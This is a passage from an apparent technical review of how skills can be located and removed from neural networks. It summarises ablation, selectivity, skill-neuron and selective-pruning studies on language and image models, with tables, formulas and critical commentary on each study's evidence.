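The strongest evidence for modularity comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models of 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. It sorted the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

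Every problem had a near-twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The team estimated each neuron's importance as

(activation on the twin − activation on the original) × (change in the answer's score per unit of activation)

They then listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Lists for tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and lists for tasks in different domains by 3.0%. Different forms of arithmetic problem used largely the same neurons, whereas the small networks had duplicate adders.

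Han and colleagues also tested the lists by ablation. They replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with the values those neurons had on the twin problems, then measured how much accuracy fell on every other task.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
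| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The pattern held in both directions between domains, a double dissociation, and was similar in all six models. Replacing the activations with averages or zeros gave similar results. Models without the language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly, while those without the physical reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

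This is encouraging for removal, but none of these losses is close to complete. The models averaged 81 to 85% in each domain before ablation, so even the formal reasoning ablation left a good part of the skill in place. Removing more of it would require ablating more neurons, and the next ones on the list may be less specific. The scoring method also gives a neuron zero if its activation is the same on both twins, even if the model can't solve either problem without it. The lists therefore favour neurons that affect which answer the model gives, and may miss neurons that many tasks share. The 3.0% overlap is also far above the 0.05% or so that two random lists would have.

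Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that models have finer modules when they can do the tasks, which may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little structure in smaller models. But the two teams used different tasks and units, so model size may not explain the difference in their results.

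Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, made a more detailed map. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large collection. They clustered the features of Gemma2-2B by their responses to different tasks into 270 groups, called parcels. They tried no more than 300 groups, so the exact number probably isn't very meaningful. Texts that strongly activated the same parcel were more alike than texts that activated different ones, and many parcels had counterparts in two other models.

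Sun and colleagues then suppressed the parcels most closely linked to a capability, and the probability of the correct answer fell further than when they suppressed unrelated parcels. The difference was statistically reliable, but statistical reliability doesn't measure how completely the skill would disappear. In their map, each capability depends on a weighted set of parcels, and higher-level capabilities draw on a more varied set. A developer using this map to remove "reasoning" would have to cut many parcels, and other skills would probably need some of them.

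### Separate functions in shared neurons

Two skills can be separable even if they use exactly the same neurons, because the modules can be combinations of neurons. For example, one skill might depend on x + y and another on x − y, where x and y are the activations of two neurons. Setting x to zero damages both skills. Replacing x with (x − y)/2 and y with (y − x)/2 removes only the first skill, because the sum is then always zero while the difference is still x − y.

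Saha and colleagues found real cases of this in small recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They concentrated on two tasks, which were responding in the opposite direction to a signal and reporting which of two signals was stronger. They scored the double dissociation between these tasks, with zero meaning no selective damage. In networks with the softplus activation function, ablating separate sets of neurons scored 0.59. In networks with the tanh activation function, it scored 0.00, and a search for a better division of the neurons reached only 0.08. Allowing combinations of neurons at right angles to one another raised the tanh score to 0.37, and more general combinations raised it to 0.47.

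Failing to separate two skills by cutting neurons therefore doesn't prove that the skills are inseparable. Saha and colleagues also report separate combinations for grammar and meaning in language models. They mainly measured whether sentences with the same structure, or the same meaning, lay close together in the corresponding part of the internal vector. This is weaker evidence than the recurrent networks provide, because the model may not use the information that an observer can separate.

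### Which skills are likely to separate

A reasoning skill should separate fairly well from the ability to write fluent sentences, at least in a large model. This separation has the best support, because Han and colleagues found it in six models by ablation, and even GPT-2 showed the basic division. Physical and social reasoning should also separate from each other and from mathematics, but less cleanly, and only in models that are good at them.

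Mathematics and programming are much less promising to separate. Han and colleagues found that they share many important neurons. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), which groups the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without using predefined skills, also finds programming, mathematics and science close together. A developer who removes coding should therefore check for damage to mathematics before testing general knowledge. It is even harder to separate a skill from a broader one that contains it, such as Python from programming.

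It is hard to predict whether translation could be removed without harming other skills. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* places linguistics and translation at a hub where other modules meet, which suggests that removing them would harm other skills. When Han and colleagues ablated language neurons, reasoning was almost unaffected, but those neurons controlled choices such as whether a verb should be singular, and translation requires much more than that.

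The form of a task, as well as its subject, affects which parts of a network it uses. Two skills with similar inputs and the same kind of answer may share parts even if the reasoning is different. A skill that appears in several formats may have a separate copy for each, although this seems less common in large models than in small ones.

These are only tendencies, and a developer can check a particular pair before cutting anything. To do this, the developer scores every unit on the forget set and on the retain set, lists the most important units for each, and compares the overlap with that of two random lists. A large overlap is a good reason to redefine the skill or to try combinations of neurons instead. A small overlap is less conclusive, because Hanna and colleagues found that circuits that share few connections could still do related tasks. The developer should therefore also ablate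 the top units for the skill and measure how performance changes on both sets.

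## Why a unit that responds to a task may not be needed for it

Ablation shows directly whether a network needs a unit, but it takes a separate run through the test data for every unit, or about 459,000 runs for the feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Recording activations takes one run for all of them, so it would save a lot of work if the units that respond most selectively to a skill were also the ones the skill depends on. Researchers first debated whether they are in image classifiers, where recognising one class of image serves as a small, well-defined skill.

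### Measuring selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, gave every unit a class selectivity index, which they adapted from measures that neuroscientists use for brain cells. They averaged the unit's activation over the test images of each class and calculated

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the average for the class that activates the unit most, and r is the average over all the other classes. Activations in their networks are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

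Take four imaginary units in a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals.

| Imaginary unit | m | r | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to trucks, and weakly to everything else | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Responds equally to all four vehicles, never to animals | 4 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Responds equally to all ten classes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Responds very faintly to trucks, never to anything else | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

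The faint truck unit gets a perfect score on the class selectivity index, although its output may be too small to affect anything. The unit with a score of zero might detect edges, which are necessary for recognizing every class. The vehicle unit separates vehicles from animals without error but scores no higher than the imprecise truck unit. Morcos and colleagues knew that the index undervalues units with information about several classes, so they repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results.

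### Selective units and overall performance

The team tested a small feed-forward network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. They set one neuron or filter at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. They then ranked the units by selectivity and by this increase, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

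In the digits network, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons did almost no damage when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective filters tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective filters did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

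The CIFAR-10 figure overstates the negative relationship between selectivity and importance. Most of the correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Selectivity also rises with depth in these networks, while ablation does more damage in early layers, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity were unrelated to importance within each layer. Selectivity is still a poor score for choosing which filters to remove, because in the later layers, where filters are most selective, it didn't predict which ones the network could spare.

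Morcos and colleagues set units to zero because fixing filters at their average activation did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks.

They also tested how much networks depend on single directions in general, meaning the activation of one unit or of a weighted combination of units. They shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that a network could only learn the shuffled ones by memorising them, and then ablated units in random order. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same true labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The team's explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a random ablation is more likely to remove something the network uses.

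The networks a developer wants to edit are usually good, and these results suggest that losing most individual units does little harm to a good network. They don't show that it would withstand the loss of well-chosen units, because the experiments removed units in random order.

### Damage to particular classes

*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* measured how ablation affected a network's performance on all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and looked at each class separately. One of their networks, AlexNet, was trained to sort photographs of places into 365 classes. Removing a filter in its last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms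 by 15. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the filters in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Both teams can be right because the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops when every class has the same number of test images. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. If removing a filter that detects some general texture lowers accuracy on every class by one point, overall accuracy also falls by one point, so a ranking by overall damage puts the texture filter far above the bed filter. Zhou and colleagues found that removing less selective filters did more damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but removing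 more selective filters did more damage to whichever class suffered most.

Removing a skill requires the second kind of measurement. The forget set corresponds to one class and the retain set to the other 364, and cutting an ideal unit would barely change the overall score.

Some class will do badly after almost any change to a network, so the worst drop among 365 classes will look fairly large by chance. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of filters. They replaced a layer's activations with the same number of random combinations at right angles to one another, which preserves all the information. Then they set one combination to zero and converted the rest back. Removing a real filter generally hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, so the specialisation of individual filters isn't just an effect of picking out the worst class.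 The two kinds of removal differed very little in their effect on overall accuracy.

Selectivity is still an imprecise guide to what a filter does. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a filter's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, which class's accuracy would fall most if the filter were removed. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38% of filters. That is far better than the roughly 0.3% expected from random guessing, but it still means the prediction was wrong for most filters.

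Training methods also affect how much individual units specialise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them, greatly reduced the damage that losing one filter could do to any class. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also reduced it. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in most of their convolutional networks, while Zhou and colleagues' main network had none. This may explain some of the difference in emphasis between them.

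### Ranking units by importance to one class

If selectivity is imprecise, an alternative is to ablate each unit separately and rank the units by how much accuracy the network loses on the class in question. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this for the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they had trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the filters on training images and measured the effect of removing them on other images, so that a filter would not count as important just because it mattered for a few particular photographs.

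The four filters that mattered most for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%, on a test where guessing scores 50%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7% but reduced accuracy over all classes to 2.1%. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 filters reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the rest reduced it by only 3.6 points. In this layer, about 4% of the filters are both necessary and nearly sufficient for one class.

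The ski resort cut worked well, but it also damaged other classes. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell from 53.3% to 52.6%, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly affected. But ski resorts are only one class in 365, so losing them altogether could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The other 0.4 points or so must come from other classes, most likely snowy and mountainous places, and are equivalent to about 15 classes losing 10 points each. Bau and colleagues also found that the filters with the most recognisable meanings, such as snow, tend to be important to many classes, so a unit with a clear label can be a poor one to delete.

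Broader visual skills can separate too. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed separate systems for them, although nothing in their design encouraged this. Such cuts, which neuroscientists call lesions, could impair face recognition or object recognition separately. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. But *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* notes that even double dissociations like this one can mislead about causes when they are based on damaging one region at a time.

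### Training selectivity up or down

Ablation has a limitation that no choice of class or test can fix. It can show what happens when a network loses a selective unit it was trained with, but not whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, answered that by changing the training. They trained image classifiers to minimise

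classification loss − α × (average selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and training data | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
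| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No effect |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | Fell by about 2 points |

Rewarding selectivity was harmful even at the lowest setting they tried, and at the highest the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25%.

Selectivity might have moved from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. The classes were therefore still easy to tell apart close to the output by looking at many units together.

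A network can therefore recognise a class well without any units that favour it strongly, and a search for selective units in such a network would find nothing to cut. However, this is only weak evidence about whether an ordinary network needs its selective units, because it may depend on them even if it could have learned without them. Leavitt and Morcos also tested only image classifiers, and the earlier language results they review conflict. In one study, ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating others, while in another, ablating a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text had no clear effect.

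### Encoded information and used information

For language models, researchers often use a probe instead of selectivity. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. If a probe can read a property, the activations encode it, but the model may not use it, as the ablations in *When Skills Fail to Compose* showed.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether neurons that respond to a property are also needed for it. They used Multilingual BERT, a transformer that represents each word by 768 numbers at every layer. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the running vector, not feed-forward neurons. They compared three ways of ranking these neurons for properties such as tense, number and gender. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second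 built up a set greedily, at each step adding the neuron that most improved a statistical classifier. The third and simplest used the difference between a neuron's average for, say, masculine words and its average for feminine words.

Antverg and Belinkov compared three methods of ranking neurons. The greedy method chose the best small sets for reading out a property, but it was usually the worst of the three when they altered the chosen neurons and watched the model's predictions. The simple difference in averages lagged in the reading test but found the neurons that most affected the output. The reading test was itself unreliable, because some probes did better with a random or deliberately reversed ranking than other probes did with their own best one, so a good score may only mean that the probe is good.

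They altered neurons in two ways. Ablation set the chosen neurons to zero. The alternative, which they call translation, shifted each neuron from its typical value for one label towards its typical value for another:

new value = old value + c × (average for feminine words − average for masculine words)

with the two averages swapped for a feminine word. The multiplier c was largest for the top-ranked neurons. A successful intervention changes the property and nothing else, so that the model predicts the same Spanish word in the other gender.

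| 50 neurons for Spanish gender, layer 2 | Predictions that were wrong | Same word, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shifted | 49% | 37% |

In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero out about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without causing more errors. When they zeroed out enough neurons to cause errors, the model tended to predict common words or stray punctuation, not the wrong gender.

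The most likely explanation is redundancy. If many neurons indicate that a word is masculine, setting 50 of them to zero removes only some of the evidence. Shifting them adds evidence that the word is feminine, which can outweigh the rest if the shift is large enough. The shift here was large, moving the top-ranked neuron by eight times the normal difference between genders. It therefore shows that the later layers respond to these neurons, but not that they depend on them. Shifting is useful for changing a model's output, but the failed ablation matters more for deleting its knowledge of gender, because the model did almost as well without those 50 neurons.

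The same problem has recurred in newer models, in a recent dispute over "hallucination neurons". Earlier research had reported that a tiny set of feed-forward neurons both predicts and controls a language model's tendency to make up answers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. On a set of trivia questions, their probe used only nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons. Given one made-up answer and one correct answer, it picked out the made-up one about 81% of the time.

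They then suppressed the nine neurons and, as a control, random neurons from the same layers. Matching the layers is useful because ablation can do much more damage in some layers than in others. Accuracy was 49.6% for the intact model, 47.2% with the nine neurons suppressed and 48.2% with the random ones suppressed, so the drop in the control was more than half as large. In the medical model, suppressing seven selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while the control raised it by 1.8. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have an effect beyond the random baseline. That conclusion seems too strong, because their significance test compared suppression with the intact model, not with the control. Removing the neurons also made the answers slightly less accurate, whereas the aim of deleting "hallucination neurons" would be to make them more accurate.

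Their other checks are more convincing. Of the 22 neurons they selected across three sets of questions, 19 had activations that correlated strongly (above 0.7, ignoring the sign) with those of at least one unselected neuron. A probe that is penalised for using many neurons will pick one from each correlated group more or less arbitrarily, so different samples of the data gave noticeably different selections. Deleting the selected neurons would leave the neurons correlated with them in place. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the interventions harmed other abilities, which they call the most important next step.

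### Choosing a score

These experiments suggest some rules for anyone scoring units before a removal.

- Score each unit by the damage to the skill itself, and record the damage to each retained task separately. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for both purposes.
- Use selectivity or probe weights only to draw up a shortlist, then ablate the units on it. If 10,000 of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons make the list, this saves about 98% of the runs. It will miss units that the skill shares with everything else, but a developer would usually want to spare those anyway.
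- Ablate units in groups as well as singly, and include the units whose activations correlate most strongly with the ones chosen.
- Draw the random cuts for the baseline from the same layers as the chosen units, and test the difference between the two directly.
- Rank the units on one sample of data and measure the damage on another. It is also worth repeating the ranking on a few resampled versions of the data. If the top units keep changing, the list is probably a sample from a larger group.
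- Judge a planned deletion by ablation, even if shifting the same units changes the model's output dramatically.

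## Finding and pruning neurons tied to a skill

Activations take little compute to record, so researchers often use them to pick a set of neurons, then disturb or delete the set to check the choice. One such method, the search for skill neurons, picks neurons whose activations predict the right answer on a task. Another, selective pruning, deletes neurons that are more active on examples of the skill than on other material.

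### Neurons that predict the answer

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer transformer with 110 million weights. RoBERTa fills in blanked-out words, and each position in it has access to the text both before and after it. The team used seven classification tasks: three on the sentiment of reviews or tweets, two on how a pair of sentences relate, and two on the topic of an article.

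To get the model to do these tasks, they used prompt tuning. They put 127 extra vectors in front of each text, as though the vectors were words. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only these vectors until the model correctly filled a blank with "Positive" or "Negative". They then scored every feed-forward neuron as follows.

1. Average the neuron's activation at one of the extra positions over the training texts. This average is the threshold.
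2. Take a separate set of texts. Count the neuron as answering "positive" when its activation is above the threshold and "negative" when it is below.
3. Work out the accuracy of these answers. If it is under 50%, subtract it from 100%, because a neuron that reliably goes quiet on positive texts is just as informative.
4. Keep the best result among the 127 positions, and average it over five separate runs of prompt tuning.

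For a task with three labels, they split the job into two yes-or-no questions and took equal numbers of neurons from each.

On film reviews, the single best neuron predicted 91.6% of the labels correctly, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with its tuned prompt. On judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the best neuron scored 86.0% and the model 85.7%. On tweets, which could also be neutral, the best neurons reached only 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the model.

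Picking the best of roughly 37,000 neurons at 127 positions will select some that scored well by chance. But the review scores are based on more than 13,000 texts, so chance could raise the score of a neuron that guesses at random by only two or three percentage points. The best neurons in an untrained copy of the model scored 52.8%.

Wang and colleagues next added random noise to the activations of the top neurons. Accuracy fell much further than when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The top neurons for one sentiment task also mattered more to the other sentiment tasks than to tasks of a different type. Similar tasks produced similar rankings, especially in the later layers. Replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with random words barely changed the rankings (the average Spearman correlation was 0.87), so the neurons don't depend on those two words.

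These results seem to conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues, who found that selective units were no more important than others. Wang and colleagues therefore also ranked their neurons by the class selectivity index. Disturbing the neurons it ranked highest did no more damage than disturbing random ones, whereas disturbing those ranked highest by their own threshold method did much more damage on all seven tasks. The difference may arise because the index compares class averages, which a few extreme activations can dominate, while the threshold method counts how many individual examples a neuron classifies correctly.

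### Whether the neurons were there before tuning

Wang and colleagues argue that these neurons arose in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, rather than in prompt tuning. When they replaced the tuned vectors with random ones, the best neuron still classified 78.1% of film reviews correctly, and with a prompt in ordinary English it classified 83.3% correctly. They also adapted the model in two other ways, by adjusting only the constants in each layer and by inserting small new layers. Both methods leave the neurons' input and output weights unchanged, yet disturbing the neurons found by prompt tuning made these versions perform worse too.

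The argument is convincing for sentiment and topics but weaker for reasoning about pairs of sentences. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the best neurons scored 74.7% with tuned prompts but 39.8% with random ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The weights came from pre-training, but their role in this task seems to depend a good deal on the tuned prompt.

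Wang and colleagues also tested whether a small set of neurons was sufficient for a task. In the top nine layers, they kept the best 2% of neurons for the task, froze the other 98% at their average activations, and tuned new prompts for the reduced model. It scored 89.3% on film reviews, down from 91.8%, and 70.0% on the three-way sentence task, down from 76.8%. Those losses are small for such a large cut, but the lowest three layers and all the attention heads were still working, and the new prompts could adapt to what remained of the model.

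### What a predicted label shows about a skill

A sentiment judgement is a single word, so one can check whether a neuron's activity matches it, but writing a program has no such label. Searching for neurons that distinguish code from prose would mostly find neurons that recognise code, and a model needs more than those to write it.

The method can also miss neurons a task depends on. Suppose a neuron responds to opinionated adjectives and activates equally for "wonderful" and "dreadful". The model may need it to classify a review as positive or negative, but the neuron would score 50% because its activation doesn't distinguish the two labels. Conversely, a neuron that only passes on the model's final classification would score close to 100%. Adding noise to that neuron would disrupt the answer but leave intact everything the model used to reach it.

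So a high score, together with damage from noise, shows that a neuron helps produce one particular answer, but not that deleting the neuron would remove the understanding behind that answer. Wang and colleagues also had no retain set of general text to measure what else the model would lose. They point out that they tested one small model, in English, on classification only.

### Scoring neurons on two datasets

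Selective pruning does away with labels. Pochinkov and Schoots ran the forget set and the retain set through a model and summarised each neuron's activations, z, on each set. They tried four summaries:

frequency = share of tokens for which z is above zero

absolute = average of |z|

root mean square = √(average of z²)

standard deviation = √(average of (z − m)²), where m is the neuron's average activation

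They call these importance functions, although they measure how active a neuron is, not how much damage removing it would do. They reason that most activations are near zero, so a neuron that moves away from zero is probably passing on information. The standard deviation rates a neuron stuck at a single value as uninformative, however large that value is.

The score for each neuron is a ratio:

score = importance on forget set / (importance on retain set + ε)

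where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The neurons with the highest scores go first. The ratio has a convenient property. A neuron's effect on the running vector depends on the size of its output column as well as on its activation, but the output column is the same for both datasets, so its size cancels out.

Here is an invented example with two neurons and four tokens from each dataset. Neuron A has activations of 0, 6, 0 and 2 on code and 0, 0, 1 and 0 on general text. Neuron B has 5, 3, 5 and 3 on code and 4, 4, 6 and 2 on general text.

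| Importance function | A on code | A on text | A's score | B on code | B on text | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Absolute | 2.00 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.0 |
| Root mean square | 3.16 | 0.50 | 6.3 | 4.12 | 4.24 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation | 2.45 | 0.43 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Neuron B is twice as active on code as neuron A, but all four functions rank A first because B is just as active on general text as on code. The ratio can also give high scores to neurons that have little effect. A neuron that averaged 0.02 on code and 0.001 on general text would score nearly 20 if ε were tiny. Cutting it would change almost nothing, but it would take up a place among the neurons to be removed.

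After each 2% cut, Pochinkov and Schoots scored the remaining neurons again, because other parts of a network can take over from deleted ones. In OPT-1.3B, rescoring made little difference at first. Later, when they kept removing neurons according to the original ranking, the model sometimes got better at code. A developer would stop much earlier, at whatever loss on the retain set seemed tolerable.

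### Cutting code out of language models

In OPT-6.7B, the largest model pruned, accuracy fell 35% on code and 5% on general text. The pruning looks more selective when measured by perplexity. When perplexity on general text had doubled, perplexity on code had risen 64-fold. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens fell to half its original value on general text and to one sixty-fourth on code.

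This is a real separation, but a model with twice its original perplexity is noticeably damaged. The damage also grew fairly steadily as pruning continued. There was no small group of code neurons whose removal eliminated the skill without harming the rest of the model.

Pochinkov and Schoots compared feed-forward neurons with attention neurons, the individual numbers an attention head produces before it writes to the running vector. The table gives the largest gap they found between the drop on code and the drop on general text.

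| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons were a better target than attention neurons in every model except Pythia, where there was no real difference. Pruning whole attention heads was worse than pruning either kind of neuron. In OPT-1.3B, after 20 steps and on a different accuracy measure, pruning heads gave a gap of 15.1, against 65.6 for feed-forward neurons and 37.6 for attention neurons. A head is a fairly coarse unit, so removing one to reduce coding ability also removes whatever else it does.

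The choice of importance function hardly mattered for OPT's feed-forward neurons but mattered a lot for Galactica's. Average absolute activation was the most reliable function overall.

*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) gives some reason for caution about activation scores. It applied selective pruning to Mistral 7B and a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) and again found groups of task-specific neurons, which overlapped more or less depending on the tasks. But some of the pattern also appeared in models with random weights. An untrained neuron can respond more to code than to prose simply because the two contain different tokens. A high ratio is therefore not enough to show that a neuron learned anything about programming, and the evidence has to come from the drop in performance after pruning.

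### The dropout hypothesis

Meta trained OPT and Galactica with dropout, while EleutherAI, a research group, trained Pythia without it. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make models harder to prune selectively, because training with randomly missing units should spread each skill across the network. Instead, Pythia was the least separable of the language models, and the gap between feed-forward and attention neurons was largest in OPT. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, and that applying it to attention neurons as well might make those easier to prune.

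The evidence for this is weak because the models differ in many other ways, including their training data and, in OPT's case, the activation function. EleutherAI also trained Pythia on the Pile, which was the retain set. A clean test would be to train the same model with and without dropout, then prune both versions.

This appears to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that dropout reduced the harm that losing a single filter could do to an image class, but the results could both be right. If dropout led a network to spread its coding ability over several neurons used only for code, losing one of them would do little damage, while losing all of them would remove the coding ability and little else.

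### When pruning breaks the whole model

Pruning by this ratio can also badly damage the model's general abilities, which is a more serious problem than wasted cuts. When Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning to reduce toxic output in Llama 2 7B, they removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons at each step. After two steps, the model's MMLU score could fall to 0% and its perplexity could exceed 100,000. This didn't happen when they pruned only attention neurons. They suspect they had deleted a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which affect how the model rescales its running vector from layer to layer.

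Scoring neurons by a ratio does not prevent this. A neuron with an average activation of 1,500 on the forget set and 1,000 on the retain set scores only 1.5, but that may be enough to rank it near the top when the two datasets are similar. One precaution would be to exempt neurons with extreme activations on the retain set, or at least to ablate them one at a time before including them in a cut.

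### Removing a class of images

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried removing narrower image categories than birds, one at a time, from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared their method with several others. These are the results for rockets.

| Method | Accuracy on the other classes | Accuracy on rockets | Rocket photographs identified as training data |
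|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 93.9% | 98.6% |
| Retraining from scratch without rockets | 90.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Further training on the other classes | 85.5% | 60.1% | 1.2% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 88.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Selective pruning | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Zero accuracy on rockets is easy to achieve by blocking the network from answering "rocket", so the last column gives a harder test. A second classifier uses the network's outputs to predict whether the rocket photographs were in the training data. The target is the retrained network's 3.2%, since any network trained without rocket photographs would give about that figure, and selective pruning comes closest to it.

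Selective pruning did slightly worse on mushrooms. Accuracy on the other classes was 89.5%, but the network still recognised 3.0% of mushrooms, and the second classifier identified 2.8% as training data, compared with 0.7% after retraining. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks individual weights, was nearly as good on both classes. Three other methods left accuracy on the other classes between 83.7% and 87.6%. On this evidence, selective pruning is at least competitive for removing a class, but two classes are a small sample, and recognising rockets is a much narrower skill than writing code.

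### What to put in a neuron's place

Besides zero and the mean, a resampled value or the peak value can replace a neuron's output. A resampled value is the neuron's activation on a different input. The peak value is its most common activation, found by sorting its activations into narrow bins and taking the bin that holds the most.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared all four replacement values in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They ablated attention neurons at random, so the experiment doesn't test the removal of a skill. The table shows accuracy on general text or images after they replaced half the attention neurons. For resampling in the language models, it shows the best of three versions.

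| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

Setting neurons to the peak did the least damage in the two language models, but only by a few points. In the vision transformer, peak, mean and zero did not differ meaningfully. At 90% ablation in RoBERTa, however, zero did less damage than the peak, leaving 11.2% accuracy rather than 6.4%. The three values are nearly the same for most of these neurons, so the choice matters for the minority whose activations cluster away from zero or in two places.

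Resampling did so badly because a value from another input carries information about that other input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the component was carrying. Only deletion shows how much the model needed the component. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

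a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's

No other value chosen independently of the input can do less harm on average, so any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a resampled value instead must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small, using the task of naming the person who receives a gift. For the median component (an attention head or a whole feed-forward layer), replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as setting it to zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Setting a typical component to zero therefore exaggerated its importance about nine times. The exaggeration should be smaller for single feed-forward neurons, which are usually close to zero, but their figures don't cover those.

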